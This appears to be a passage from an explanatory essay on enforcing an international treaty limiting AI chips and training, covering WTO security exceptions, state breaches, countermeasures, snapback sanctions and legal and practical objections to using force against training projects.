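World trade law is a weaker constraint than it appears. Its main agreement on goods lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security in certain situations, including war and other emergencies in international relations. The United States argues that each government alone judges when this exception applies. World Trade Organization panels rejected this view in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, and in 2022, in cases about American steel tariffs. The United States appealed the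 steel rulings to a body that has lacked enough judges to hear appeals since 2019, so those rulings are not binding.

China filed a complaint about the American chip controls in December 2022, but it is unlikely to get an enforceable ruling while appeals remain blocked. Treaty members can therefore probably restrict trade with a violator, but the violator can use the same exception to restrict trade with them.

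### When a state breaks the agreement

A treaty also has to distinguish a smuggler's offence from a government's. If a company hides chips and its government investigates honestly, the government has met its obligations, even if it fails to convict anyone. It breaks the agreement if it runs a hidden project itself, refuses inspectors or protects the people responsible. Singapore's long investigation of Megaspeed would probably satisfy a duty to investigate, so the other members would have no grounds for punishing Singapore.

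Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach lets the other parties suspend their own obligations. They can also take countermeasures, such as withholding a benefit they owe, as long as these are proportionate and do not involve force. The table compares the main choices.

| Response | Who decides | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The states concerned | Corrects mistakes and recovers missing records | A guilty state can use it to gain time |
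| Suspended chip supply | Exporting members, or automatic | Stops the violator's computing power from growing | Leaves installed chips running |
| Trade measures | Each member | Makes continued refusal expensive | Members lose trade too, and can expect retaliation |
| Referral to the Security Council | Its 15 members | Binds every country in the UN | Slow, and five countries have a veto |

If a member refuses to let inspectors into a site with 10,000 H100s, consultation makes sense for the first week, because the refusal may be a misunderstanding or a dispute over secrecy. After that, delay becomes dangerous, because the site could complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about a month.

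The UN Security Council can be slow to punish violations. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, but the Council did not impose its first sanctions until December 2006. In those 15 months, 10,000 H100 chips could perform more than 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The United States and China, whose violations would matter most, could also each veto any resolution against themselves.

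Treaty drafters can make penalties take effect unless members vote to stop them, so that no single country can block them with a veto. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suspended UN sanctions but provided for their return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which weakened their effect. An AI treaty could similarly suspend chip deliveries a week after a refused inspection, until members voted to resume them.

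Such a suspension would put pressure on a country like Brazil, which imports all its advanced chips. It would also limit the harm to everyone else, because a month's delay in supply hurts a member far less than general sanctions would. It would put little pressure on the United States, where most AI chip designers are based, and less each year on China as its own industry grows. The other members could withhold lithography machines, memory or packaging from those two countries, but they would take large losses themselves. In practice, the main restraint on each of the two would be the likelihood that the other would stop complying too.

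### Why proposals that include force are contested

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement whose members would start with sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and could disrupt a dangerous project if these failed. The paper argues that a halt has to cover every country. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and if both countries paused, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. If one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, members cannot let any country refuse to halt. The authors hope that members would rarely have to carry out a credible threat.

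The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Training a model is not an armed attack in any accepted sense. A treaty cannot make force lawful against countries that never joined it, and those are the most likely targets. A cyberattack that only shut down a training run would raise fewer legal objections than a missile strike, but the target might not distinguish between the two.

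Using force also requires better evidence than inspectors are likely to have. Their methods could easily flag more honest sites than guilty ones, and a second check is hardest to arrange in a country that refuses entry. A mistaken strike kills people and, if the target has nuclear weapons, could start the catastrophe that the treaty was meant to prevent, whereas a company listed by mistake loses money and can be taken off the list.

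Attacks on nuclear sites suggest that force can also make a programme harder to monitor. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret work on nuclear weapons. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify where more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was. The attacks did destroy equipment that would have taken years to replace. An attack on a data centre would also destroy chips, but copies of the model weights could survive on a few disks elsewhere. The targeted government would also have a strong reason to spread its remaining chips among sites too small for satellites to find.

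Many governments that would accept inspections and chip limits would probably refuse to sign an agreement that authorises attacks, especially if two countries decided when to launch them. If the agreement left out force, a state that believed its survival was at stake might still attack, but the other parties would not have approved the attack in advance, and the state would have to justify it under the UN Charter.
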